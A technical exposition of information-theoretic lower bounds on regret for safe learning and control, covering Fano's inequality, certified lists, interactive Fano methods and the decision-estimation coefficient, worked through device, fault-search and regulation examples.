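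A bound with this kind of slack is usually called a *weak converse*. It shows that too little evidence keeps the failure probability bounded away from zero, while a strong converse shows that the failure probability goes to one. *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (2026) classifies KL-based bounds as giving only weak converses and uses other divergence measures to seek stronger bounds.

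The difference is largest when the evidence is a sizeable fraction of what the learner needs. A device with headroom of 18.4 would supply 9.2 nats, half the requirement. The exact KL form then shows that the controller fails to commit on at least 46% of healthy devices, but the true minimum is 91% if the readings are normally distributed. The KL form is still useful because it needs only an upper bound on the divergence, which is often all one can compute.

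### The lost share tends to one

For long horizons, Saligrama states the result as a limit. Let $\beta$ be the supremum of $I_{\text{pre}}(T)$ over all horizons. If $\beta$ is finite, the allowance $\alpha_T$ goes to zero and $\zeta_T$ is negligible compared with $G_T$, then the worst-case regret of any uniformly safe policy is eventually at least a fraction

$$\tfrac12 e^{-\beta}$$

of the oracle gap, up to an error that vanishes as $T$ grows. For the device, with $\beta = 1$, this is 18%.

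The constant comes from the explicit relaxation. Under the same conditions, the paper's exact inequality implies that the lost share tends to one. To see this, we use the logarithmic cap on the probability of committing, which Garivier and colleagues obtain by splitting the binary KL. The learner commits under the target with probability at most

$$\frac{\beta + \log 2}{\log(1/\alpha_T)} .$$

Putting this into the linear profile and dividing by $G_T$ gives, for every uniformly safe policy,

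$$\frac{R_T(\pi;\theta)}{G_T} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\beta + \log 2}{\log(1/\alpha_T)} - \frac{\zeta_T}{G_T} .$$

The middle term tends to zero because its numerator is fixed and its denominator grows without bound, and the last term vanishes by assumption. On the device, the limit cannot exceed one because the regret of permanent caution is exactly $G_T$.

Any fixed amount of headroom leaves a safe controller losing almost the whole gap once the horizon is long enough. With 5 nats, the loss at 10,000 rounds is still at least 70% of the gap. An engineer who looked only at the limit $\tfrac12 e^{-\beta}$ might think that much headroom nearly solved the problem, because raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 reduces the guaranteed loss from 18% of the gap to 0.3%.

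The table shows the minimum regret for the original device with $\alpha_T = T^{-2}$, and how slowly the lost share rises.

| Rounds | Oracle gap | Explicit form | Exact form | Share lost (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 955 | 176 | 864 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,859 | 1,813 | 9,191 | 93.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 998,586 | 184,000 | 956,000 | 95.7% |

The lost share of the gap tends to one even if the evidence $I_{\text{pre}}(T)$ is unbounded, as long as it grows more slowly than $\log(1/\alpha_T)$. For example, with $\alpha_T = T^{-2}$, evidence of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ would still leave the learner with a vanishing share of the gap.

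The vanishing allowance, on the other hand, is essential. The rule $\eta = T^{-2}$ becomes stricter as the run gets longer, so part of the loss may come from the rule rather than from the shortage of evidence. If the rule instead permits 1% of worn devices to overheat, whatever the horizon, the guaranteed loss stays at 64% of the gap. But the gap grows in proportion to $T$, so regret is linear under either rule.

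The same inequality has a much milder consequence in ordinary bandit theory. Garivier and colleagues compare a target bandit, in which a given arm is not the best, with an alternative in which it is. They require the learner to do well in every bandit, so in the alternative it must pull the other arms only a tiny fraction of the time. This requirement corresponds to the commitment allowance, and it implies that the learner needs about $\log T$ nats when the target is true. The learner can obtain them by pulling the given arm. The number of pulls needed is about $\log T$ divided by the divergence per pull, which leads to the familiar logarithmic regret. The device controller needs about twice as many nats under the $T^{-2}$ rule, but no number of safe rounds will supply them.

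### How much evidence a given regret requires

One can also read the theorem in the other direction and ask what a performance target demands of the system. Suppose some uniformly safe policy has regret at most $r$ under the target. By the linear profile, it fails to commit with probability at most $(r+\zeta_T)/G_T$. Saligrama combines this with the explicit form to get

$$I_{\text{pre}}(T) \;\ge\; \left[\log\frac{1}{2\left(\alpha_T + \frac{r+\zeta_T}{G_T}\right)}\right]_+ .$$

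Therefore, if the allowance tends to zero and $\zeta_T$ is negligible compared with $G_T$, a learner whose regret is a vanishing share of the gap needs evidence that grows without bound.

The exact inequality gives a more demanding condition,

$$I_{\text{pre}}(T) \;\ge\; d\left(1 - \frac{r+\zeta_T}{G_T},\; \alpha_T\right),$$

as long as the first argument is at least $\alpha_T$. For small allowances it has a simple approximate reading. To recover a share $s$ of the oracle gap, the learner needs at least $s\log(1/\alpha_T) - \log 2$ nats, ignoring $\zeta_T$. So the evidence required is roughly proportional to the share recovered, and recovering nearly all of the gap takes nearly $\log(1/\alpha_T)$ nats, or $2\log T$ under the usual rule.

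For the device over 10,000 rounds, the exact condition requires at least 8.5 nats of evidence to recover half the gap. The explicit condition gives a lower bound of zero, so it does not rule out a controller recovering half the gap with no evidence. Recovering 99% of the gap requires at least 18.2 nats by the exact condition and 3.9 by the explicit one.

These figures imply hardware requirements. With headroom of 2 and wear of 1, the available evidence is $1/\sigma^2$ nats, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sensor noise. $\sigma$ has to fall from 1 to 0.34 or less to recover half the gap, and below 0.24 to recover 99% of it. A designer who cannot improve the sensor would instead need headroom of at least 17 to recover half the gap or 36 to recover 99%, ignoring a small change in what the cautious plan earns. These are necessary conditions, and with normal readings the real requirements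 are higher.

### Choosing the worst alternative

So far the worn device has had a wear of exactly 1. In practice wear could take any value between 0 and some maximum, and a policy must then be safe for all of them. The theorem applies to each pair separately, so we can choose whichever alternative gives the largest bound:

$$R_T(\pi;\theta) \;\ge\; \sup_{\theta'}\; \rho_T\Big(\theta,\theta';\;\psi_{\alpha_T(\theta,\theta')}\big(I_{\text{pre}}(T;\theta,\theta')\big)\Big).$$

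The definition of commitment depends on the alternative. A device with wear $\theta'$ can withstand commands whose squares sum to at most $2/\theta'$, so the controller commits relative to that device when the sum exceeds this limit.

Choosing a less worn alternative lowers the cap on evidence, but it also makes the oracle gap smaller, because the alternative tolerates more use and a controller that protects it earns more. For a healthy target over 10,000 rounds, the evidence is at most $\theta'$ nats and the gap is $10{,}000 - \sqrt{20{,}000/\theta'}$.

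| Wear of the alternative | Evidence (nats) | Oracle gap | Explicit form | Exact form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9,859 | 1,813 | 9,191 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9,800 | 2,972 | 9,452 |
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 9,698 | 3,892 | 9,538 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 9,293 | 4,464 | 9,261 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 8,000 | 3,980 | 7,996 |

Choosing the alternative well more than doubles the explicit form, which is largest at a wear of about 0.04. The exact form peaks near 0.22 and changes much less, because it was already close to the full gap.

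Saligrama optimises the explicit form of the bound for general parameters. The best alternative approaches the healthy device at the rate $T^{-1/3}$, and the bound approaches half the maximum reward. The factor of one half again comes from the relaxation, since $\tfrac12 e^{-D}$ cannot exceed one half even when the readings contain no evidence. With the exact form, the bound approaches the maximum reward.

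In another of his examples, Saligrama does use the exact form. A regulator holds a system near its set point by deploying reserve power, at up to $U$ per round. Deploying reserve may also draw on a hidden security margin $d_0$, at an unknown rate $\gamma$ per unit. The target is $\gamma = 0$, where the regulator can use the reserve freely. For an alternative with $\gamma > 0$, it can deploy at most $d_0/\gamma$ units before committing, which limits the evidence to

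$$\frac{\gamma\, U d_0}{2\sigma^2}$$

nats. The oracle gap is at least $cT - B/\gamma$, up to a bounded term, for constants $c$ and $B$ that depend on the system. We now let the alternative depend on the horizon and take $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{T}$. The evidence goes to zero, while the gap remains $cT$ minus a term of order $\sqrt{T}$. So regret is at least $cT - o(T)$, the entire linear part of the gap. For a run of 10,000 rounds, this alternative draws one hundredth of a unit of margin per unit of reserve. A possible side effect that weak is enough to keep the regulator from using its reserve freely.

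### When the gap is only of order $\sqrt{T}$

Linear regret requires a linear gap, and not every target has one. Suppose the device's wear is known to be between 0.5 and 1. If the true value is 0.5, the oracle's squared commands can total 4 instead of 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the oracle earns 200 units and the cautious plan earns 141, so the oracle gap is 59.

Before commitment, at most a quarter of a nat of evidence separates the two devices, and a safe controller loses at least 98% of the gap, or 57 units. Relative to the gap, the obstruction is as severe as before, but 57 units over 10,000 rounds is less than 0.006 per round. Both the gap and the loss grow only as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round goes to zero, which meets the usual standard for success in learning theory even though the controller never learns anything.

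To avoid this ambiguity, Saligrama defines success relative to a scale. A learner attains the oracle at scale $a_T$ if its worst-case regret over the class grows more slowly than $a_T$. On this class of devices, permanent caution attains the oracle at scale $T$, but no safe controller attains it at scale $\sqrt{T}$. If the class also includes a healthy device, no safe controller attains it even at scale $T$. Anyone quoting such a lower bound should therefore state both the size of the gap and the share lost.

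### What the theorem does and does not cover

The proof compares two distributions of the stopped record and uses the data-processing inequality for one event. It does not require Markov dynamics, linearity, normally distributed noise or a learner that observes the full state. It does not require absolute continuity either, although the formula that writes the divergence as a sum over rounds does. Applying the result requires only a commitment rule and bounds on the three quantities for that rule.

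Safety enters the proof through the allowance, so any risk rule that limits how often the learner commits under the alternative also works. One such rule caps conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of runs. If committing causes a loss of at least $m$ under the alternative, losses are never negative, and the cap is $c$, then $\alpha_T \le c/m$, because the average loss over all runs is no larger than the average over the worst ones. When $c$ is smaller than $m$, we can improve the bound by counting only the worst runs. For example, suppose overheating causes a loss of 100 and the average loss in the worst 5% of runs may not exceed 1. Saligrama's bound gives an allowance of 1%, but committing in more than 0.05% of runs would break the rule.

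The theorem does not cover rules that budget the total amount of violation. Such a rule lets a learner overstep a limit in every run, provided the amounts are small enough, so the allowance can be 1, which makes the lower bound vacuous. This freedom can help the learner considerably. In *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024) found that a learner can keep its regret to order $\log^2 T$ while its total violation grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

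## Many alternatives: Fano's inequality and certified lists

When we apply the binary theorem to every pair in a larger class, we may assume a different policy for each pair, the one that gathers the most evidence about it. A real learner has one policy for all pairs. This difference matters when the learner has to search, but not on the device, where the same probes test for every level of wear.

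Saligrama gives an example with eight components, one of which has a fault that the controller cannot observe directly. Each round of full operation moves the faulty component a step closer to its safety limit, and the controller can safely run at full operation for 36 rounds. In each round it points its only sensor at one component. The reading has standard deviation 1, and its mean is 2.5 if that component is faulty and 0 otherwise.

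One look therefore provides up to $2.5^2/2 = 3.125$ nats. To tell location 3 from location 5, the controller can point the sensor at location 3 in all 36 rounds and collect 112.5 nats, far more than the roughly 13.8 needed for an error rate of one in a million. The same holds for each of the 28 pairs. It would also hold for every pair among 1,000 components, even though 36 looks would cover less than 4% of them. A bound that considers one pair at a time therefore does not reflect the difficulty of searching many components with few looks.

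### Fano's inequality

To bound how well one policy can do across all $M$ environments, we treat the true environment as random. Let $J$ be uniform on $1, \dots, M$, let $S$ be the learner's record, and let $\hat J$ be its guess of $J$. A guarantee that holds in every environment also holds on average over $J$, so a lower bound on the average error is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

The *mutual information* between $J$ and $S$ is

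$$I(J;S) = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M D(P_j\,\|\,\bar P), \qquad \bar P = \frac1M\sum_{k=1}^M P_k,$$

where $P_j$ is the distribution of the record in environment $j$. It measures the average evidence for the true environment against a blend of all of them, and it never exceeds $\log M$. Robert Fano proved in the early 1950s, for communication channels, that

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat J \ne J) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(J;S)+\log 2}{\log M}.$$

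For the proof, we compare two ways of producing the pair $(J,S)$. In the real one, the record comes from environment $J$. In the other, we draw the record from $\bar P$ without looking at $J$. The KL divergence of the real pair from the unrelated one is exactly $I(J;S)$. Let $a$ be the probability that the guess is right in the real case. In the unrelated case this probability is $1/M$, however clever the guess. The data-processing inequality then gives

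$$d(a,\,1/M) \;\le\; I(J;S).$$

We have already solved this inequality for a safe learner, with the allowance $\alpha$ in place of $1/M$. The same simplification gives $a \le (I(J;S)+\log 2)/\log M$.

With two candidates, the simplified form gives no useful bound because the $\log 2$ in the numerator equals the denominator, so Le Cam's two-point bound is the better tool. With many candidates, the result depends on how they are chosen, which *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) describes as something of an art. Adding candidates raises $\log M$. The candidates should be close enough that the data barely distinguish them, but far enough apart that a learner can perform well only by identifying the true one.

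### Keeping a list

A learner can often earn more by ruling out some candidates, even if several remain. A *certified list* is a set of remaining candidates that contains the true one except with a stated small probability. Suppose the list misses the true candidate with probability at most $\eta$ and has more than $L$ members with probability at most $\delta$, and let $\varepsilon = \eta+\delta \le 1/2$. Saligrama proves that

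$$I(J;S) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\log\frac ML - h(\varepsilon),$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a biased coin.

The proof of Fano's inequality works here with $L/M$ in place of $1/M$, because a list of at most $L$ candidates contains $J$ with probability at most $L/M$ when the record is independent of $J$. Dropping a non-negative term from the binary KL then gives the result. Saligrama's proof instead adds up the uncertainty that remains once the learner has its list, which is at most $\log L$ when the list is short and correct and at most $\log M$ otherwise.

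Ignoring $\varepsilon$, halving the list takes at least $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, whether the learner goes from eight candidates to four or from two to one. Identifying one candidate among eight exactly takes at least 2.08 nats. For an unknown number on an interval, lengths replace counts, and a learner with 1 nat can narrow the interval to no less than 37% of its original length.

### Eight locations and 36 looks

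The controller earns 1 unit per round during the 36 rounds of testing. It then chooses a list of locations to protect for the rest of a 1,000-round run and divides its output and protective effort equally among them. If the list has $k$ locations and includes the faulty one, the controller earns $1/k$ per round. If the list omits the faulty location, the system violates its limit in the next round and earns nothing more. Dropping a location is therefore a commitment relative to the environment in which that location is faulty.

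Saligrama's elimination rule keeps a running total for each location. Each look at location $j$ adds the logarithm of the ratio between the reading's likelihood if $j$ is sound and its likelihood if $j$ is faulty. The rule drops $j$ when the total reaches $\log 10^6 = 13.8$. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the rule ever drops the faulty location is at most $10^{-6}$. The next look always goes to the remaining location with the fewest looks so far.

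In 100,000 simulated runs, this policy earned an average of 0.389 per round. A robust controller that protects all eight locations earns 0.157 and the oracle earns 1, so using the list recovers 27.6% of the difference between them. The average list had 3.62 members. The policy isolated the faulty location in 10.6% of runs, shortened the list without isolating it in 88.9%, and ruled out no locations in the rest. Narrowing the list from two locations to one adds 0.5 per round, more than the 0.375 gained by narrowing it from eight to two.

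No run lost the true location. This is weak evidence by itself, because a policy with exactly the permitted error rate would usually make no mistakes in 100,000 runs.

### How much the list bound rules out

To apply the list bound we need a cap on the information in 36 looks. A reading depends on $J$ only through whether the controller inspected the faulty location, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most $\log 2$ nats. Saligrama's sensing-window bound adds this up over the looks. In general, for signal $\mu$ and noise $\sigma$,

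$$I(J;S) \;\le\; N\min\left\{\log 2,\; \frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\right\}.$$

Here $\log 2$ is the smaller number. Exact localisation requires 2.08 nats, so the bound rules it out only when there are fewer than 3 looks. With 36 looks the cap is 25 nats, twelve times the requirement, so the bound does not restrict the controller.

Part of the slack comes from capping each look at $\log 2$ nats. Three yes-or-no questions can identify one of eight candidates only if each question splits the remaining candidates in half, and this sensor checks one location at a time. The first look has a one in eight chance of finding the fault, so it gives at most 0.38 nats of information. Even a noiseless sensor would need seven looks to be sure of finding the fault.

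The risk level accounts for more. Mutual information is an average over runs, and excluding a one-in-a-million mistake adds almost nothing to an average. Tightening the permitted error from 1% to $10^{-6}$ raises the information required for exact localisation only from 2.00 nats to 2.08, but the elimination rule requires 13.8 nats for each candidate it rejects. A look at a sound location supplies 3.125 nats on average, so a rejection takes at least 4.4 looks, and a little over five once we allow for overshoot. Rejecting seven locations takes about 36 looks, and the controller also uses some on the faulty one, which is why so few runs finish in time.

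A pairwise bound does reflect the risk level. Let $j$ be the faulty location and $k$ another one, and let $N_j$ and $N_k$ be the numbers of looks at each. Kaufmann and colleagues' lemma gives

$$3.125\;\mathbb{E}_j[N_j+N_k] \;\ge\; d\big(\mathbb{P}_j(k\text{ dropped}),\,10^{-6}\big).$$

If the controller almost always drops $k$, the right side is 13.8 and the two locations need at least 4.4 looks between them, which rounds up to 5. The pairwise bound is therefore sharper here than the list bound, which requires only 3. The pairwise bound is still far below 36, and it would be the same for 1,000 locations.

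It also exposes a weakness in the elimination rule. In the inequality, a look at the faulty location counts as much as a look at the sound one, and it counts against all seven alternatives at once. The rule ignores looks at the faulty location when it decides whether to reject a sound one. A better rule would drop $k$ when the average likelihood of the record under the other seven hypotheses is a million times its likelihood under $k$. Ville's inequality applies to that ratio too, so the safety guarantee is unchanged. By a rough count, a controller that looks at each location once and then returns to the leading candidate would isolate the fault after about 14 looks on average. It needs 36 under the elimination rule, so the rule limits it more than the evidence does. Saligrama offers the elimination rule only as proof that partial certification can be safe and does not claim that it is optimal.

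### When the learner chose its own data

Fano's inequality still holds when the learner chooses its own data, but the information is harder to bound because the distribution of the record depends on the learner's policy.

Raginsky (2010), in *Divergence-Based Characterization of Fundamental Limitations of Adaptive Dynamical Systems*, dealt with this for an arbitrary controller attached to a system that is known only to lie in some set. The prior uncertainty is $\log N(r)$, where $N(r)$ is the largest number of systems in the set that are all at least a distance $r$ apart. For any controller and any method of identifying the system among these candidates,

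$$\log N(r)\cdot\min_\theta \mathbb{P}_\theta(\text{correct identification}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^T D_t + \log 2 .$$

Here $D_t$ is the average divergence of the output's distribution in round $t$, given the past, from a reference prediction. The controller's inputs add nothing to the sum, for the same reason as in the chain rule. The analyst may choose any reference prediction, and the mixture of all the candidates' predictions gives the smallest sum. That mixture is usually hard to compute, but the prediction of a single nominal model is easy.

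Raginsky applies the bound to a linear system whose next state is $A$ times the present one, plus the control input and normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The $n \times n$ matrix $A$ is unknown. Any controller with persistent excitation, which a safe learner may lack, needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{n^2\sigma^2}{\epsilon}\log\frac1\epsilon$$

rounds to bring its average regret below $\epsilon$ for every such matrix. The factor $n^2$ is the number of unknown entries.

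The classical methods also require that no decision has low loss under two different candidates. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* that this separation condition often fails in interactive problems. For example, protecting all eight locations is safe wherever the fault is.

Their *interactive Fano method* replaces the condition with a count of lucky successes. Fix an algorithm, a prior over models $M$, and a loss $L(M,X)$ that depends on the model and the record $X$. Choose any reference distribution $Q$ for the record. Now draw a model from the prior and, independently, a record from $Q$, which Chen and colleagues call ghost data. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the loss is below a threshold $\Delta$. Since the record has nothing to do with the model, such a success is pure luck. If $a$ is the probability of a loss below $\Delta$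 with real data, then

$$D_f\big(\mathrm{Bern}(a),\,\mathrm{Bern}(\rho)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_M\big[D_f(P^M, Q)\big],$$

where $P^M$ is the distribution of the real record under $M$ and $\mathrm{Bern}(a)$ is a coin with probability $a$ of heads. $D_f$ can be any *f-divergence*, a family of distance measures that obey the data-processing inequality. The family includes total variation and the KL divergence in either direction. So the real success rate can exceed the lucky one only by as much as the average divergence permits.

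*Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) breaks the proof into three steps: reduce the loss to a yes-or-no event, apply data processing, and solve for $a$. It also replaces the event with a random bit whose probability depends on the loss, as Garivier and colleagues did for quantities between 0 and 1. This yields lower bounds on conditional value at risk, which suit safety problems better than bounds on the average loss.

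The classical methods are special cases. With KL divergence, the blend as reference and $\rho \le 1/M$, we get Fano's inequality back. With total variation, two candidates and $\rho \le 1/2$, we get Le Cam's two-point bound. Assouad's method is for environments made up of $d$ yes-or-no facts, where the learner pays for each one it gets wrong. If a wrong answer costs enough that the losses under "yes" and "no" always add up to at least $2\Delta$, a two-point argument for each fact gives a total expected loss of at least

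$$\frac{d\Delta}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest total variation between environments that differ in one fact.

The method fixes an algorithm first, so it applies directly to a uniformly safe policy and its stopped record. Covering every policy requires an upper bound on the divergence that holds for all of them. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) includes this bound in the theorem by taking the worst algorithm inside the divergence condition, so a single threshold works for all algorithms and a range of failure probabilities.

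### A reference without a signal

Choosing $Q$ well gives a much better bound for the eight locations. We take as the reference a system with no fault, where every reading is pure noise, and use the KL divergence with its expectation under that reference. In this system the looks at the eight locations add up to $N$ under any policy, so the divergence averaged over the possible faults is exactly $3.125N/8$.

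A controller that always names one location is right by luck one time in eight. If it may be wrong with probability at most $10^{-6}$, the inequality becomes

$$\frac{3.125\,N}{8} \;\ge\; d\left(\tfrac78,\,10^{-6}\right) = 11.7,$$

so $N$ must be at least 30. The direction of the divergence is essential. In the other direction, we would take the expectation in the true environment, where the controller may have found the fault early and spent all its remaining looks on it. The average divergence could then be as large as $3.125N$, and the inequality would require only a single look.

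The table compares the minimum number of looks under the three bounds. In the 99% columns, the controller may return a longer list in up to 1% of runs, while the probability of dropping the true location stays below $10^{-6}$.

| Bound | 8 locations, always isolate | 8 locations, isolate in 99% of runs | 1,000 locations, isolate in 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| List bound with $\log 2$ per look | 3 | 3 | 10 |
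| Pairwise | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reference without a signal | 30 | 10 | 1,470 |

The fall from 30 to 10 shows how much a fallback helps. A controller that must always name a location has to be almost certain even when the readings are confusing, while one with a fallback can return all eight locations in those runs. For 1,000 locations, only the reference without a signal accounts for the number of looks the search takes. With 36 looks, it implies that a controller fails to isolate the fault at least 88% of the time. The true figure is above 96%, since even a perfect sensor would find the fault in only 36 of 1,000 cases, and the controller would have to guess in the rest.

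### The decision-estimation coefficient

Finding a good reference took some knowledge of the problem. The *decision-estimation coefficient*, or DEC, which Foster and co-authors introduced in 2021, gives a recipe that works for bandits and reinforcement learning in general. For a reference model $\bar M$ and a small radius $r$, one version is

$$\mathrm{dec}_r(\bar M) = \inf_p\,\sup_M\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}[L(M,\pi)] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\big[H^2(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi))\big] \le r^2\Big\}.$$

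The learner picks a distribution $p$ over decisions $\pi$. An opponent then considers the models that are hard to distinguish from $\bar M$ using those decisions, and picks the one under which the decisions do worst. $H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, another f-divergence. A large coefficient means that the learner finds out too little about the model from decisions with low loss.

With the worst choice of $\bar M$, the coefficient bounds regret from below and above. Under some regularity conditions and up to logarithmic factors, regret over $T$ rounds is at least $T$ times the coefficient at a radius of about $1/\sqrt T$. There is also an algorithm whose regret is at most $T$ times the coefficient at a radius of about $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal M|/T}$, plus a smaller term, where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of models. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\log|\mathcal M|$ in the number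 of rounds needed.

Chen and colleagues trace this gap to the two-point argument behind the DEC lower bound. They recover the bound from the interactive Fano method by putting the whole prior on one model, which the analyst picks after seeing the algorithm. The bound reflects the difficulty of exploring but not the difficulty of working out which of many models is true. For example, in a linear bandit, where the expected payoff is a linear function of a $d$-dimensional decision, getting within $\Delta$ of the best payoff takes about $d^2/\Delta^2$ rounds, but the DEC lower bound gives only $d/\Delta^2$. Chen and colleagues obtain the missing factor of $d$ by capping the mutual information that any algorithm can gather in $T$ rounds.

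They also propose a measure of the estimation cost, the *fractional covering number*:

$$N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\Delta) = \inf_p\,\sup_M\frac{1}{p\big(\pi : L(M,\pi)\le\Delta\big)}.$$

The fractional covering number $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ is the reciprocal of the best chance of hitting a good decision by blind guessing. If one round carries at most $C$ nats relative to some reference model, every algorithm needs at least $(\log N_{\mathrm{frac}}(2\Delta) - 2)/(2C)$ rounds to keep its average regret below $\Delta$. For reward maximisation, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm whose number of rounds grows polynomially with $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$, so a structured bandit problem is learnable exactly when $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ is finite for every $\Delta$. The gap between the two bounds is exponential, and the covering number alone cannot close it, as search problems show. When one of $M$ locations has a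 fault, the covering number is $M$ whichever sensor is used, but a sensor that can test half the locations at once finds the fault in about $\log_2 M$ tests, while one that tests a single location at a time needs on the order of $M$.

Neither quantity includes a safety constraint. The lower bounds still hold for safe learners if the loss is the same, because safe policies are a subset of all policies. However, they may not capture most of the extra loss caused by the safety constraint. The upper bounds do not carry over to safe learners, because their algorithms may try unsafe decisions.

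## Bounding the evidence that safe actions can produce

Proving a lower bound on safe learning requires a cap on the precommitment information, and finding one is usually the hardest part of applying the theorem to a new system. The device was an easy case because the evidence from each command is exactly half the headroom it uses. Saligrama shows that a similar argument works for any limited resource, provided that dividing its use among smaller actions does not increase the total evidence.

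### The finite-expenditure lemma

Let $S_t \ge 0$ be the amount of some limited resource that the action in round $t$ uses up, calculated from the history and the action. Suppose there are constants $B$, $\kappa$ and $r \ge 1$ such that every uniformly safe policy satisfies, in every run,

$$\sum_{t<\tau} S_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad k_t \le \kappa S_t^{\,r} \quad\text{for all } t<\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the commitment time and $k_t$ the divergence from one reading, as in the stopped identity. Then

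$$I_{\text{pre}}(T) \le \kappa B^r .$$

The proof uses the fact that no $S_t$ can exceed $B$, so $S_t^{\,r} \le B^{r-1} S_t$. The sum of $S_t^{\,r}$ over the rounds before commitment is therefore at most $B^r$, and the evidence terms $k_t$ add up to at most $\kappa B^r$ in every run. By the stopped identity, the divergence between the stopped records is the average of this sum of evidence terms under the target, so it has the same upper bound. This holds for every permitted policy, so the bound also applies to the largest divergence any of them can reach.

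If $B$ is the same for every horizon, the cap is too. For the device, $S_t$ is the squared command, $r = 1$, $\kappa = 1/2$ and $B = 2$, so the cap is the familiar 1 nat.

Saligrama also sketches an aircraft example in which commands can be positive or negative. A command $u$ produces a noisy flutter signal with mean $\theta u^2$ and uses $\theta^2 u^4$ of a fatigue budget. When the target is $\theta = 0$, the evidence from each command is $\theta^2u^4/(2\sigma^2)$ for an alternative $\theta$, so evidence is again proportional to the budget used and $r$ is 1.

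### When small probes help

On the device, small and large probes yield the same evidence per unit of margin. Small probes are much worse if a command $u$ uses $u$ units of margin instead of $u^2$ and still yields $u^2/2$ nats, which is the case $r = 2$. With a margin of 2, two probes at full command then yield 1 nat, twenty probes at a tenth of full command yield 0.1 nats, and 200 probes at a hundredth yield 0.01 nats. If commands lie between 0 and $U$ and add up to at most $B$, their squares add up to at most $\min\{B^2, UB\}$. The bound $UB$ follows from $u^2 \le Uu$.

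If $r$ is below 1, small probes are better and the lemma fails. Suppose the device's sensor instead counts metal particles. A healthy device sheds none, and a worn one sheds a Poisson-distributed number with mean $u$. A worn device sheds no particles in a round with probability $e^{-u}$, so a round with no particles provides $u$ nats of evidence that the device is healthy. Evidence is proportional to the command, but headroom falls with the square of the command, so $r = 1/2$.

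With this sensor, a controller could run the device at a command of 0.144 for 96 rounds, using 1.99 of a worn device's 2 units of headroom. If no particle appeared, the controller would have 13.8 nats of evidence, enough to switch to full command with a one-in-a-million risk. Over 1,000 rounds it would earn about 918 units on a healthy device, whereas no safe controller can earn more than about 136 with the original sensor.

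The lemma also requires $S_t$ to be non-negative. Suppose instead that commands can be negative and the margin changes by the command itself, so that reversing a command restores the margin. A controller could then alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ indefinitely. On a worn device, the margin would move back and forth between 2 and 1, and each reading would supply half a nat, so the controller would have the 13.8 nats after 28 rounds. The sum of the commands stays small because they cancel, but the sum of their squares grows every round.

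### Regulation with an unknown constraint direction

Saligrama applies these ideas to linear regulation, a standard control problem in which a controller keeps a state near zero and is penalized for squared deviations and squared control effort. The controller has two channels, with commands $u_t$ and $v_t$. One of them draws on a hidden safety margin that starts at $d_0$, but the controller is not told which. In the target, the second channel draws on the margin and the first can be used freely; the alternative reverses these roles.

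The controller sees the state exactly, but this doesn't help because the state moves in the same way in both environments. It also gets one noisy reading per round, whose mean is the command on the channel that draws on the margin. This mean is $v_t$ under the target and $u_t$ under the alternative, so

$$k_t = \frac{(u_t - v_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

**One-sided commands, linear margin.** Both commands lie between 0 and $U$, and the state follows

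$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + w - u_t .$$

The constant disturbance $w$ would hold the state at $\bar x = w/(1-\rho)$ if the controller did nothing. The loss in each round is $x_{t+1}^2 + \lambda(u_t^2 + v_t^2)$. The margin falls by the value of the command on the channel that draws on it. The controller commits when its total use of the first channel exceeds $d_0$.

Before commitment, the commands $u_t$ therefore add up to at most $d_0$. If the run is safe under the target, the commands $v_t$ do too. The differences $|u_t - v_t|$ then add up to at most $2d_0$, and none of them exceeds $U$. Runs that are unsafe under the target need separate treatment, because nothing limits $v_t$ there except $U$. They occur with probability at most $\eta$, so

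$$I_{\text{pre}}(T) \le \frac{\min\{4d_0^2,\,2Ud_0\}}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{TU^2\eta}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\eta = T^{-2}$, the last term vanishes as $T$ grows.

Under the target, the oracle can cancel the disturbance with $u_t = w$, at a cost of about $\lambda w^2$ per round. A controller that never commits can use only $d_0$ units of the first channel in the whole run, so the state stays close to $\bar x$ most of the time, at a cost of about $\bar x^2$ per round. The oracle gap is therefore at least $(\bar x^2 - \lambda w^2)T$ minus a constant.

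**Signed commands, quadratic margin.** The one-sided result could be an artefact of forbidding negative commands. In the second variant, commands range from $-U$ to $U$, and each round brings a request $s_t$ of $+1$ or $-1$ that the controller sees before it acts:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + w s_t - u_t - v_t, \qquad x_1 = 0.$$

Each command on the channel that uses the margin now reduces it by the square of the command. The sign of the command doesn't matter, so reversing a command uses more margin instead of restoring it. The controller commits when $\sum_t u_t^2 > d_0$.

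On a run that is safe under the target and free of commitment, the squares of each channel's commands add up to at most $d_0$. By the triangle inequality for vectors, the squares of $u_t - v_t$ then add up to at most $4d_0$. Adding the contribution of unsafe runs, we get

$$I_{\text{pre}}(T) \le \frac{2d_0}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2U^2T\eta}{\sigma^2}.$$

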